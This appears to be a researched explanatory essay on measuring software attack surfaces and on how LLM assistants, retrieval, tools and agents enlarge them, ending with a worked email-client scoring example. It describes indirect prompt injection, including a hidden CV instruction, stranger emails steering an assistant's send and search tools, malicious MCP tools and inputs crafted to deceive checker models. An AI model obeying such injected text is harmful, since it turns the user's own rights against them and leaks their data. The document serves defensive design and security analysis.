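# Measuring how language model features change the attack surface of existing software

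## What an attack surface is, and what a language model feature adds to a program

The attack surface of a program consists of the parts that an attacker can use to send data in or get data out, such as network connections, input forms, files that the program reads, and functions that other programs can call. Security engineers have used the idea since the early 2000s, mainly to compare successive versions of a product. Software makers are now adding features that run on large language models (LLMs) to e-mail clients, office suites and customer databases that were not designed for them. LLMs are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. An LLM feature may answer questions, look up stored documents or act for the user, and each of these abilities can create a new way for outside data to enter the program or for data to leave it.

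### Exposure and vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in code or design that lets an attacker do something the makers did not intend. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can "try to enter" it, affect it or extract data from it. An exposed point is part of the attack surface even if it contains no vulnerability.

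*Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003) recounts that Microsoft's security staff, while preparing Windows Server 2003, wanted to know how much more secure a product in development was than the one on sale. Neither Microsoft nor the academics Howard asked could answer. Howard found a narrower measure that could be calculated, the number of features open to attack, whether or not anyone could exploit them. Howard compares software to banks, which will all always be targets but do not necessarily all have weaknesses a robber could use.

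The size of a program's attack surface does not determine how many vulnerabilities it has. A mail server that listens on a dozen network ports may have few flaws left after twenty years of scrutiny, while a small utility with a single input box may pass whatever the user types straight to its database. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, likewise say that a large measurement does not imply many vulnerabilities. In their account, a larger surface means that an attacker can probably exploit existing flaws with less effort and do more damage with them.

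Exposure is worth examining because nobody can list a program's undiscovered flaws before release, but its makers can list its exposed parts. Since most code probably contains some flaws, Manadhata and colleagues think it prudent to choose the system with the smaller surface. On product design, Howard argues that attackers cannot reach a flawed feature if it is not running by default. Howard adds that switching a feature off is a second line of defence, and that developers must still review and test its code.

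### From assistant to agent

An e-mail client without an LLM feature fetches, stores and displays messages and sends what the user writes. Its attack surface is already considerable, because anyone who knows the user's address can put a message into the store, and the code that unpacks messages and attachments must handle whatever arrives. But the meaning of a message has no effect on the program. If a message asks the recipient to forward something to the accounts department, the program forwards nothing unless the user tells it to.

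The simplest addition is an assistant. The program joins the user's typed request to fixed instructions from the developer, known as the system prompt, and sends the combined text to a model, which often runs on another company's servers. The program then displays the text the model returns. This adds a network connection to the program, along with code to send the prompt and handle the reply.

*LLMs in Applications*, a guide by Include Security, a consultancy that tests clients' software, advises developers to treat the model's output as untrusted, because a reply passed unchecked to a web browser can carry a script that then runs there. Scripts of this sort are an old problem on the web. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) collects research on such cases and describes the model as passing familiar web flaws from one layer of an application to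 another.

Retrieval means fetching documents or records and placing them in the model's input. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on systems that combine models with tools, describes the common method. The program converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index of stored passages for those with the closest numbers, and appends them to the model's input. With retrieval, the e-mail assistant can answer a question about a delivery date from a message that arrived three weeks ago.

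Retrieval may take little new code, but it lets more people supply the model's input. Without it, only the developer and the user do so. Retrieval adds everyone who can write to the store, which for a mailbox means anyone. Manadhata and colleagues had already described this indirect route for ordinary software, in which an attacker sends data into a system by writing to a file that the system later reads. With retrieval, every stored message becomes such a file. Retrieval can also leak data, because if the index ignores access rights, the assistant can show users documents they have no right to see.

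A tool is a function that the model can call, such as sending a message or reading a file. The developer lists each tool's name, purpose and required details in the model's input. When the model outputs a call, ordinary code in the program extracts it, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The function may be decades old. E-mail clients, for example, have always sent mail when the user clicked a button. With the model added, generated text can also trigger the function, and that text depends on everything in the input, including messages from strangers. For this reason Dehghantanha classes the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output the program must check before acting on it.

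Include Security suggests testers assume that a user may be able to read or do whatever the model can. Its example is an imaginary support chatbot that can reset the secret token on a customer's account. The only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt that limits customers to their own tokens, and one customer ends up with another's. In the repaired design, the model supplies only the name of the action. The program attaches the logged-in user's credentials, which the model cannot change, and a check outside the model decides whether to allow the reset.

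An agent is a system that repeats this cycle to pursue a goal, with each tool call depending on the results of earlier ones and without a person approving every step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's typical parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. According to the guidance, each of these widens the attack surface.

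Users can often extend an agent after installing it, commonly with Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers or skills. MCP is an open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that publishes a list of tools and runs them on request. Any application that supports the standard can connect to the server, put the tool descriptions in its model's input and pass on the model's calls. A skill is a bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The instructions go into the model's input, and the scripts run on the computer with the agent's permissions.

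Extensions add text as well as functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. The attack surface of an e-mail client that supports MCP is therefore not fixed at release, because it depends partly on what each customer later connects.

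### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruitment program asks a model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and includes the CV's text in the prompt. One candidate hides a line in their CV asking for it to be approved for interview. If the attack works, the candidate gets the interview, even though the file opens normally and no hostile code runs. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never has access to the recruiter's system.

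The name "prompt injection" echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up as a command to a database. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, in which the database keeps the command separate from the data and never runs the data as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and only predicts the next token, and nothing in that mechanism makes some tokens instructions and others data. A developer can add labels that mark a passage as data, but those labels are also tokens in the same sequence.

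Present defences therefore aim to make attacks less likely to succeed. Some scan incoming text for signs of an attack, some train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, and others mark off outside content so that the model is less likely to act on it. Each can lower the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Given how current models work, David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as developers can SQL injection, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. In *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of agents, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the research on defences that these can make a successful injection less probable or help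 to detect it, but cannot eliminate it.

The harm an injection does depends on what the model can access. In the recruitment program, the worst result is a bad shortlist. In an e-mail client whose assistant can search the mailbox and send messages, the same weakness could expose private correspondence, and researchers have found flaws of this general kind in released products. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

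This makes exposure harder to separate from vulnerability. In ordinary software, an exposed part may have no flaw, and a patch can usually fix any flaw it does have. Where outside text reaches a model's input, a known weakness is present from the first day, and no available patch removes it completely. It is reasonable to expect attack surface to be a better guide to risk for LLM features than for ordinary code, but only evidence from real products can confirm this.

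### Least privilege and least functionality

A maker that cannot prevent every injection can still limit what an injected instruction could do. Two established principles apply, and people often confuse them. Least privilege concerns access rights. NIST's entry *least privilege* describes a design in which each component receives the minimum resources and authorisations it needs to perform its function. Least functionality concerns which functions a system has at all. It is control CM-7 in NIST's catalogue of security controls. The control text, reprinted in myctrl.tools' *CM-07 Least Functionality*, has organisations configure a system to provide only "mission essential capabilities" and prohibit or restrict other functions. NIST's commentary on the control, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, suggests removing unnecessary software and disabling unused ports. A companion NIST text,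 included in myctrl.tools' *CM-7 Least Functionality*, states that least functionality reduces the attack surface.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Under least privilege, the bot would see only that person's meetings. Under least functionality, the e-mail client would have a calendar tool installed and switched on only if it needed one. A program can satisfy either principle and fail the other. For example, a carefully restricted tool that hardly anyone uses still adds to the attack surface, and an indispensable search function may run with an administrator's rights.

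Least privilege leaves a gap in LLM features. Include Security recommends that an AI component should have access only to data its user could already see, and take only actions the user could already take. That stops one customer from using the assistant against another, but it gives much less protection against a stranger's e-mail, because the user's own rights are enough to read the whole mailbox and send it somewhere. Include Security also wants the user to confirm each action outside the model, which covers part of the gap. David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model should have no more privileges than a given party has while it is processing information from that party. An assistant summarising mail from an unknown sender would then have no privileged tools available.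 Least privilege then comes close to least functionality, since the surest way to keep a tool away from the sender is to switch it off.

### Two questions before release

A company about to add an assistant to an existing product needs to know whether it can measure, before release, how much the attack surface will grow. It also needs to decide which of the new capabilities should be on by default.

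Howard warned in 2003 that a software maker could distort its attack surface figures by routing many functions through a single point, so that several exposed parts were counted as one. Howard considered this a trick and hoped the industry would not use it. An assistant does the same thing by design, because one text box can give access to search, sending and deletion. A count of visible inputs would hardly change if the assistant gained the power to delete mail. Any useful measurement has to include the functions behind the box and the stored text that can influence them, and it has to follow a stated rule for extensions that customers add later.

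Howard's argument favours leaving a capability off by default until somebody needs it. The drawback is that many customers never look for the setting, so a feature that could have helped them goes unused. Least functionality does not resolve this, because NIST leaves each organisation to define what is essential to its own mission, while the maker of a mass-market program has to choose one default for customers with very different needs. David C sees a precedent in SQL injection. Databases became a core part of many websites before most of those sites were protected against it, and defaults improved only after about a decade of break-ins and data leaks. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as generative AI is added to most applications.

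## How a program's attack surface is measured

Howard's count of features open to attack became a score called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ), and later researchers built a formal measurement to replace it. A software maker can use either to compare a release with the previous one. They differ in how the analyst decides what to count and in how much the result depends on one expert's judgement.

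### Howard's score for Windows

To calculate a RASQ, an analyst lists the product's attack vectors, Howard's term for the kinds of feature that attackers have used against it. The analyst gives each kind a weight that reflects how likely attackers are to target it, then counts the instances on a running copy of the product and adds up their weights.

Howard listed 17 attack vectors and scored seven versions of Windows. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more for scripting technologies that Microsoft's browser and mail program could run. The twenty vectors include open sockets (points where a program listens for network traffic), services that start with the computer, guest accounts, and files that any user can change.

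Howard based the weights on his knowledge of Windows. An open socket adds 1.0 to the score. A named pipe, a kind of connection that outsiders generally cannot reach over the internet, adds 0.8. An installed service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service with both properties adds 2.1. An ordinary user account adds 0.7, and an enabled guest account adds 1.6.

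Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server, IIS, scored 598.3. Applying Microsoft's security checklist, which involves disabling services and removing unneeded accounts, lowered the score to 395.4. The checklist lowered the score of Windows 2000, which came with IIS switched on, from 342.2 to 305.1. The default version of Windows Server 2003 had the lowest score, and switching on IIS raised it only slightly.

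These differences fit what had happened to the products. NT 4.0 machines with IIS had been at far greater risk from Code Red and Nimda, worms that spread between computers on their own, than NT 4.0 machines without it. Code Red did not affect the locked-down configurations. Many Windows 2000 users who caught the worms did not know they were running a web server. Some agreement is to be expected, though, because Howard chose the vectors from past attacks on Windows.

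Howard and colleagues warn against reading much into the total score. If one system has ten instances of one vector and none of another, and a second system has the reverse, equal weights give both the same score even though they are open to different attacks. The sum also ignores combinations, so a socket belonging to an administrator-level service counts the same as one belonging to a harmless service. They would rather compare two configurations vector by vector, and they call it a big mistake to score Windows and Linux and declare one more secure.

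### The attempt to repeat it on Linux

Manadhata and Wing (2004), in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, tried to carry the approach over to Linux. They had no Linux equivalent of Howard's list, so they went through public records of known vulnerabilities, noted which resource each one involved, and sorted the resources into 14 classes. They could count 11 of these on all four of the systems they compared. The systems were Debian 3.0, Red Hat 9.0 as shipped, a version of Red Hat 9.0 that their university department had customised, and the customised version after a graduate student had used it for three months. Six of the classes show the pattern. (Root is the all-powerful administrator account on Linux and Unix.)

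| Resource | Debian | Red Hat as shipped | Red Hat customised | Customised, after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open network sockets | 15 | 12 | 40 | 41 |
| Services running as root | 21 | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Services not running as root | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs that run as root whoever starts them | 54 | 54 | 72 | 72 |
| Enabled user accounts | 21 | 25 | 33 | 34 |
| Files and folders anyone may write to | 7 | 7 | 21 | 37 |

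Of the 11 classes, Red Hat as shipped had the higher count in five, Debian had the higher count in one, and the two tied in five. Debian was reputed to be more secure, so the researchers took this as a sign that the idea was sound. A customised version of Red Hat was more exposed than the shipped one, and three months of ordinary use exposed it further.

The exercise also showed weaknesses in the approach. Howard had given no rule for finding attack vectors, and only ten of the twenty Windows vectors had a Linux counterpart. The researchers found no systematic way to set weights, so they treated every class as equal. This leaves it unclear whether Debian's three extra sockets matter more than Red Hat's five extra root services. The university had also replaced some standard services with versions that used stronger authentication and encryption, but these counted the same as the originals.

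A list drawn from past attacks has another drawback for anyone adding something new to a product, because it leaves out any kind of feature that nobody has attacked yet.

### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, drop the list of attack vectors. They observe that many attacks send data into a program and many others receive data from it, so they count a resource as part of the attack surface if an attacker can use it to do either, whether or not anyone has.

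The model places the program in an environment that consists of a user, a data store and the other systems with which the program can communicate. The user in this model is the attacker. The data store holds files, database records and other items that programs share. The program consists of methods, meaning the functions in its code.

A method is a direct entry point if it receives data straight from the environment. A user or another system can call the method and pass it data, or the method can read from the data store or call another system and get a result back. In a web server, the functions that accept requests, read configuration files, or call an application server are direct entry points.

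A method is an indirect entry point if another method of the program passes it data that came from outside the program. For example, a web server's login function may pass the user's details to a function in the authentication module, which makes the second function an indirect entry point. The definition applies repeatedly, so if the data passes through five functions in turn, all five are entry points.

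Exit points are also direct or indirect. A direct exit point sends data to the environment, for example by writing to a log file, returning a result to a caller or passing data to another system. An indirect exit point passes data to a method that sends it out, either directly or through further methods.

Attackers connect to a program through its channels, such as network sockets and named pipes. An untrusted data item is persistent data that both the program and the attacker can reach, and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. Files, cookies, database records and Windows registry entries can all qualify. Data that exists only while being passed to a method does not count separately, because the entry point that receives it is already counted.

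The attack surface is a triple of sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M contains the entry and exit points, C the channels, and I the untrusted data items. All three sets depend on the program's environment. For example, a method that reads a file is an entry point only if the attacker can access the file.

### When one surface is larger than another

Program A has a larger attack surface than program B if A's three sets contain everything in B's and at least one of them contains something more. If A has a socket that B lacks and B has a file that A lacks, neither surface is larger by this definition. A new release that only adds resources therefore has a larger attack surface than the previous release, but one that adds some resources and removes others does not.

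Manadhata and Wing prove that a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks. They represent the program and everything in its environment as input/output automata, which are machines that change state by taking input, output, or internal actions. When one machine takes an output action and another has an input action of the same name, both act at once and data passes from the first to the second. A potential attack is any sequence of actions by these machines that includes at least one of the program's input or output actions.

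The proof compares A with B when A has all of B's methods and one extra entry point. Every sequence possible with B is therefore also possible with A. Because the extra method is an entry point, something in the environment can send it data, either directly or through another method, so at least one sequence includes it. That sequence cannot occur with B, so A allows every potential attack that B does and at least one more.

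An extra channel leads to the same result. In the model, every channel is needed to call at least one entry or exit point, so a program without the channel can never run that method. Similar reasoning applies to an extra data item.

The theorem holds only if both programs face the same attacker in the same environment and do not differ in any resource outside their attack surfaces. If a release adds a feature and also tightens the login check, the theorem does not determine whether it allows more potential attacks than the previous one.

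The definition of a potential attack is so broad that it includes an ordinary login, because the login sends data to an entry point. Manadhata and Wing therefore prove only that a larger surface gives an attacker more sequences of actions to try. Whether more of them succeed depends on flaws in the code, which their model leaves out.

### Damage potential and effort

Counting resources gives equal weight to a function that runs as root and one that runs with few rights. To distinguish them, Manadhata and Wing consider two properties of each resource. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the resource. Effort is the work an attacker must do to acquire the access rights needed to use it.

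An analyst can estimate the damage potential of a method, channel or data item, and the effort an attacker needs to use it, by looking up its attributes. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes it over gains that privilege. For a channel, it depends on the protocol, since some protocols let the attacker send raw bytes and others restrict what can pass. For a data item, it depends on the type, because a file can contain executable code and a registry entry cannot. Effort depends on access rights in all three cases. A method that anyone can call without logging in takes the least effort to use.

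The analyst has to rank the possible values of each attribute, for example by placing root above non-root privilege. The rankings alone are enough for a comparison. Suppose two versions have the same resources, but in the newer one a method runs with higher privilege or is open to people with fewer rights. Any action that could precede the method in the old version still can, because calling the method requires no more rights than before. Any action that could follow it still can, because the attacker gains at least as much privilege as before. Every potential attack on the old version is therefore also a potential attack on the new one. This proves only that the newer version has at least as many potential attacks, which is a weaker result than the one for added resources.

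Rankings do not show how much larger one measurement is than another. To show that, the analyst assigns a number to each attribute value and divides damage potential by effort to get the damage potential–effort ratio. This is similar to a benefit-cost ratio from the attacker's side. The method uses a ratio because damage potential and effort are linked. An attacker who gains higher privilege also gains the access rights to more methods, and may be willing to work harder for that privilege.

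The full measurement has three steps. The analyst finds the sets M, C and I, estimates the ratio for every resource in them, and adds up the ratios within each set. If der stands for the ratio, the attack surface measurement is

⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

where m runs over the entry and exit points in M, c over the channels in C, and d over the untrusted data items in I. The three sums stay separate, and the authors give no rule for combining them into one number.

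### The assumption that every method is exploitable

The formula resembles the standard risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of each harmful event by its consequence and sums the products. Here, the consequence is the damage potential–effort ratio. The probability is the chance that the method has an exploitable flaw or, for a channel or data item, that the method handling its data has one. A full risk estimate for the methods would be Σ p(m) · der(m).

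Nobody can estimate p(m) well because software defects are hard to predict. Manadhata and Wing therefore set it to 1 for every resource and assume that each method has an exploitable vulnerability. They consider this cautious because a method with no known flaw may turn out to have one later. The probability then drops out, leaving the sum of ratios.

The drawback is that code quality has no effect on the measurement. Fixing a bug lowers the total only if the fix also removes a resource or changes its privilege or access rights. Treating all code as potentially vulnerable is pessimistic for most ordinary code, but less so for a method that passes outside text to a language model, because such a method is always vulnerable to prompt injection.

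### Two file servers and two mail servers

In 2007, Manadhata and colleagues applied the procedure to four open-source programs written in C. Two were file transfer (FTP) servers, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, and two were IMAP mail servers, Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 and Cyrus 2.2.10. Each has between 26,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code.

C programs normally receive or send data by calling standard library functions. The researchers listed those functions and treated any method that called one as a direct entry or exit point. They marked by hand where the code changes its privilege and where it checks the user's identity. They then used a tool that traces function calls to find each method's privilege and access rights. They counted a method once for each combination of privilege and access rights it could run under. They found channels and files by observing default installations as they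 ran.

Their totals are underestimates. They had no tool to trace data from one method to the next, so they found only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the FTP servers. Watching a program run can also miss a channel or file that it uses only occasionally.

In the calculation for Wu-FTPD, the researchers gave root privilege a value of 5 and an authenticated user's privilege a value of 3. For effort, they gave a value of 3 to methods that require a login and 1 to methods open to guests, anonymous users or people who have not logged in.

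| Privilege of the method | Access rights needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (5) | Authenticated (3) | 11 | 1.67 | 18.33 |
| Root (5) | None (1) | 39 | 5.00 | 195.00 |
| Authenticated user (3) | Authenticated (3) | 14 | 1.00 | 14.00 |
| Authenticated user (3) | Anonymous (1) | 14 | 3.00 | 42.00 |
| Authenticated user (3) | Guest (1) | 41 | 3.00 | 123.00 |
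| Total | | 119 | | 392.33 |

The 39 methods that run as root and need no login make up a third of the entry and exit points and half of the measured attack surface. A developer who wanted to shrink that surface would start with these methods, perhaps by having the program give up root privilege before it reads anything from a user who hasn't logged in.

The table below gives the results for all four servers. For three of them, the published method totals do not match the totals calculated from the published counts and values, so the table gives both figures. The difference for Cyrus is only 0.07.

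| Program | Methods, as published | Methods, summed from the published counts | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 312.99 | 322.00 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 392.33 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP | 522.00 | 473.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 383.67 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

The rankings are the same either way. Of the two FTP servers, ProFTPD has the smaller measurement for methods and Wu-FTPD for data, and they tie on channels. Of the two mail servers, Cyrus has the smaller measurement for methods and data, and Courier for channels. Manadhata and colleagues advise administrators to choose by the dimension they judge to carry the most risk. An administrator worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the mail server's machine would compare methods and choose Cyrus, while one worried about the number of open connections would choose Courier.

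### How far the weights decide the result

The researchers chose the numbers 5, 3 and 1 themselves. Manadhata and Wing accept that the choice is subjective, depends on the system and its environment, and cannot be automated. An analyst may be sure that root privilege is worse than an ordinary user's but unable to tell whether it is twice or ten times as bad.

Manadhata and colleagues recalculated the method totals with different privilege and access values to see how much the choice matters. They kept the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access level at 1, and varied the gap between successive levels from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, the order reversed, and ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1.

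When the privilege gap was 1 or 2, Wu-FTPD always had the larger total, because it has more entry and exit points. When the gap was 15 or more, ProFTPD always had the larger total, because many of its methods run under a special account with access to every file on the server. For gaps in between, the order depended on the access values. Of the mail servers, Courier had the larger total for almost every choice of values, because it has many more entry and exit points than Cyrus.

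The researchers recommend a medium gap for privilege, which for the FTP servers meant 3 to 14, and a medium or high gap for access rights. Their own FTP comparison used a privilege gap of 1. According to their analysis, the number of entry and exit points determines the ranking at that setting, and the access values have no effect on it.

The choice of weights often matters less when a maker compares two releases of one product. If the new release keeps every old resource unchanged and adds others, its total rises under any positive weights, because each added resource contributes a positive ratio. The weights then affect only the size of the increase. They can affect whether the total rises or falls only if the new release also removes or restricts something.

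### Three versions of an SAP component

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing tested the approach on three successive versions of a core component of NetWeaver, a platform from the business software company SAP. The component is written in Java, opens a single network socket and uses no persistent data items, so they measured only its methods.

The researchers had to change how they estimated damage potential because all the code on the platform runs with the same privilege. They used the source of a method's data instead of its privilege. SAP had already listed possible attacks on the component and rated their severity. For each source, the researchers averaged the ratings of the attacks that needed it. Attacks through an input parameter averaged 5, attacks through stored data 3, and attacks through another system 1.

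To turn these ratings into weights, they used a gap of 8.5 per point of severity, the midpoint of the recommended range of 3 to 14. This gave weights of 35 for a parameter, 18 for stored data and 1 for another system. They set effort at 1 for methods in public interfaces, which any user role on the platform can call, and at 18 for methods in internal interfaces, which only other parts of the platform can call. A public method with two parameters that also calls three methods of another system has a damage potential of 2 × 35 + 3 × 1 = 73, so its ratio of damage potential to effort is 73. If the same method were internal, its ratio would be about 4.

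| Version | Public entry and exit points | Internal entry and exit points | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 63 | 0 | 4,649.00 |
| S2 | 67 | 0 | 4,687.00 |
| S3 | 71 | 4 | 5,298.44 |

The second version kept all the first version's methods for existing customers and added four. The total rose by only 38, little more than the 35 that a single public parameter adds. The third version had eight more methods than the second, and the total rose by 611.44. The second increase in the total was about sixteen times the first, although the number of methods rose by only twice as much.

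The third version also made one public interface internal to reduce risk. That change alone would have brought the total below the second version's, but the new features added more than it removed. The researchers still consider it a good design decision because it limited the increase. The size of the measured reduction depends on the value of 18 for internal access, which they chose from the sensitivity analysis of the FTP servers rather than from evidence about SAP's customers.

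The tool behind these figures may be more useful than the figures to a software maker that wants to know a feature's effect before release. It is an extension to Eclipse, a program in which developers write code. It analyzes source code, lists entry and exit points with their contributions to the attack surface, and shows how the total would change if a feature were added or removed. Developers can choose a precise analysis that is too slow for large programs or a rougher one that can handle them but overestimates the surface. As in the earlier work on C programs, the tool does not find indirect entry points automatically, and an analyst still has to supply the weights.

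### Why only similar systems can be compared

Manadhata and Wing give a counterexample to their formula. One program has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first program has the larger measurement, 1,000 against 999, but most people would consider it safer because an attacker gains very little from any one of its entry points.

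The problem comes from adding many small consequences to one extreme one, a known weakness of this kind of risk calculation. Manadhata and Wing mention a separate technique that risk analysts use for such cases, but do not adopt it. They do not expect the problem to arise in practice because they compare only similar systems, whose resources and ratios are of comparable size.

They define similar systems as different versions of one program, or different programs that do much the same job, such as two FTP servers. Their method does not cover comparing a mail server with a photo editor, or Windows with Linux. They also require the two systems to share an environment. If a new release connects to an outside service that the old one never used, the analyst has to include that service in the environment for both.

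Two versions of one program usually meet these conditions, but not always. Suppose a maker removes hundreds of minor functions from a product and adds one that can do almost anything. The total may fall, even though the new function is the sort of extreme case that the authors expected similarity to rule out. The list of individual contributions would reveal the new function, so it is worth publishing, or at least reading, along with the sums.

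The model has other acknowledged gaps. It does not represent an attacker's skill or resources. It also leaves out attacks that do not rely on sending or receiving data in the ordinary way, such as inferring a secret from a program's response time. Its only user is the attacker, so it cannot separately represent a legitimate user whose rights a stranger might use.

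## A worked measurement: an email client gains an assistant

This example uses an imaginary email client whose maker adds an assistant in three steps. The scales and scores are also invented for this illustration. To keep the sums short, each function counts as a single method. A real client has thousands of methods, and Manadhata and Wing would count every one that handles outside data.

A function's damage potential is 1 if an attacker can use it only to change text shown to the user, 3 if it gives access to the user's stored data, and 5 if it acts outside the client in the user's name. Its effort is 1 if anyone who can send the user an email can use the function, and 4 if an attacker would need the user's login. Each function contributes its damage potential divided by its effort.

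### Four versions of one client

Version 0 has no assistant. Receiving mail scores 3/1 because any stranger can send the client data, and a flaw in the code that unpacks messages could expose the mail store. Only a logged-in user can search the mailbox (3/4) or send mail (5/4). The method sum is 3.00 + 0.75 + 1.25 = 5.00.

Version 1 adds a button that summarises the open message. The client passes the message to a hosted model and displays the reply. A stranger can influence the summary by writing the message, but the result is only text on the screen, so the function scores 1/1 and the sum rises to 6.00.

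Version 2 adds retrieval, so the assistant can answer questions from the mailbox and from a folder that the user shares with other people. The model writes its own search terms and can search again after reading the first results. Reading the folder is a new function and scores 3/1. Searching the mailbox is an old function, but text in a stranger's message can now influence what the model searches for, so its effort falls from 4 to 1 and its score rises from 0.75 to 3.00. The sum is now 11.25.

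Version 3 gives the model two tools, one for sending mail and one for fetching web pages. The effort for sending falls from 4 to 1, which raises its score from 1.25 to 5.00. Fetching a page scores 5/1, because the request goes to an outside server and the address can carry data. The scores now sum to 20.00.

| | Version 0 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive mail | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
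| Search the mailbox | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Send mail | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Summarise the open message | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Read the shared folder | – | – | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fetch a web page | – | – | – | 5.00 |
| **Method sum** | **5.00** | **6.00** | **11.25** | **20.00** |
| Channels (count) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Untrusted data items (count) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows are unweighted counts. Version 0 has one channel for incoming mail, one for outgoing mail, and one untrusted data item, the message store. Version 1 adds a connection to the model's provider. Version 2 adds a connection to the file server and two data items, the shared files and the index that the client builds from those files and from strangers' messages. Version 3 adds connections to the web. A fetched page would count as a data item only if the client kept a copy.

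The method sum rises by 15 points from Version 0 to Version 3. The three new functions account for 9 of those points, and the other 6 come from searching and sending, which the maker did not change. A security review limited to new and modified code would therefore miss two fifths of the increase.

### Why the old functions count for more

Manadhata and Wing define an indirect entry point as a method that receives outside data from another entry point. In Version 3, a stranger's text enters through the function that receives mail. A second function copies the text into the model's input and sends it to the provider. A third receives the model's reply and is a direct entry point, because the reply comes from an outside system. It passes the arguments in the reply to the send function, which is therefore an indirect entry point. The same reasoning applies to every function the model can call.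 If the model ran inside the client, the third function would be an indirect entry point, and the functions the model can call would still be indirect entry points.

The send function was already part of the attack surface before the assistant was added, because it sends data out and a logged-in user can call it. The assistant changes how an attacker can reach it. Under the formal model, lowering the effort needed to use an existing resource increases the attack surface measurement, even if the maker adds no new ones.

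This reasoning assumes that the model's reply can carry the stranger's data. Research on information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where the labels go, supports this. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system that gives each reply the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions in the model's input. They call this rule sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes the same position for present models and names the drawback, label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, making the labels useless.

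The email example has a similar problem. Once one source of outside text reaches the model, every function the model can call has an effort of 1. Adding more sources does not change any function's effort, although it gives attackers more places to leave instructions.

Some researchers are trying to narrow the assumption. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that scores how strongly each earlier token influenced the tokens of a tool call, then passes the most influential passages to another model, which allows or refuses the call. If the score were reliable, an analyst could leave a tool at effort 4 when no outside text had influenced the call. But the second model can also make mistakes, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that attackers can craft inputs to deceive a model used as a checker.

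The definition of an indirect entry point also requires that, after the first method finishes, the program is in a state where the second can run. Designers can do more with this condition. If the client waits for the user to confirm each message before sending it, the model's reply alone never puts the program in that state, so sending would return to effort 4 and Version 3 would score 16.25. This holds only if the user reads each message before confirming it.

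The design of the search function also affects the score. Version 2 could instead search once, using the words the user typed, before the model reads anything. The model's output would then never reach the search function or the folder reader, and both would stay at effort 4. Version 2 would score 6.75 instead of 11.25.

### A measurement taken from the code alone

A tool that reads access rights from source code would probably miss most of the increase. The 2007 study of mail and FTP servers determined these rights from where the code checks the user's identity. In the email client, every function except receiving mail runs after login. With this method, all the assistant's functions would have an effort of 4, and Version 3 would score 7.25 instead of 20.00.

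The higher figure fits the definition of effort better, because a stranger who sends an email does not need to acquire any access rights. The assistant calls the send function with the user's rights and the stranger's text. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because somebody without authority tricks it into using its own.

Newer analysis tools can follow data as well as calls. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes one that builds a dependency graph of an agent program from its source code. A query on the graph finds cases where data influenced by a prompt may reach the arguments of a sensitive tool. The graph can trace data through several agents. Such a graph could identify the indirect entry points that Manadhata and Wing's tools missed, but it would not provide the weights.

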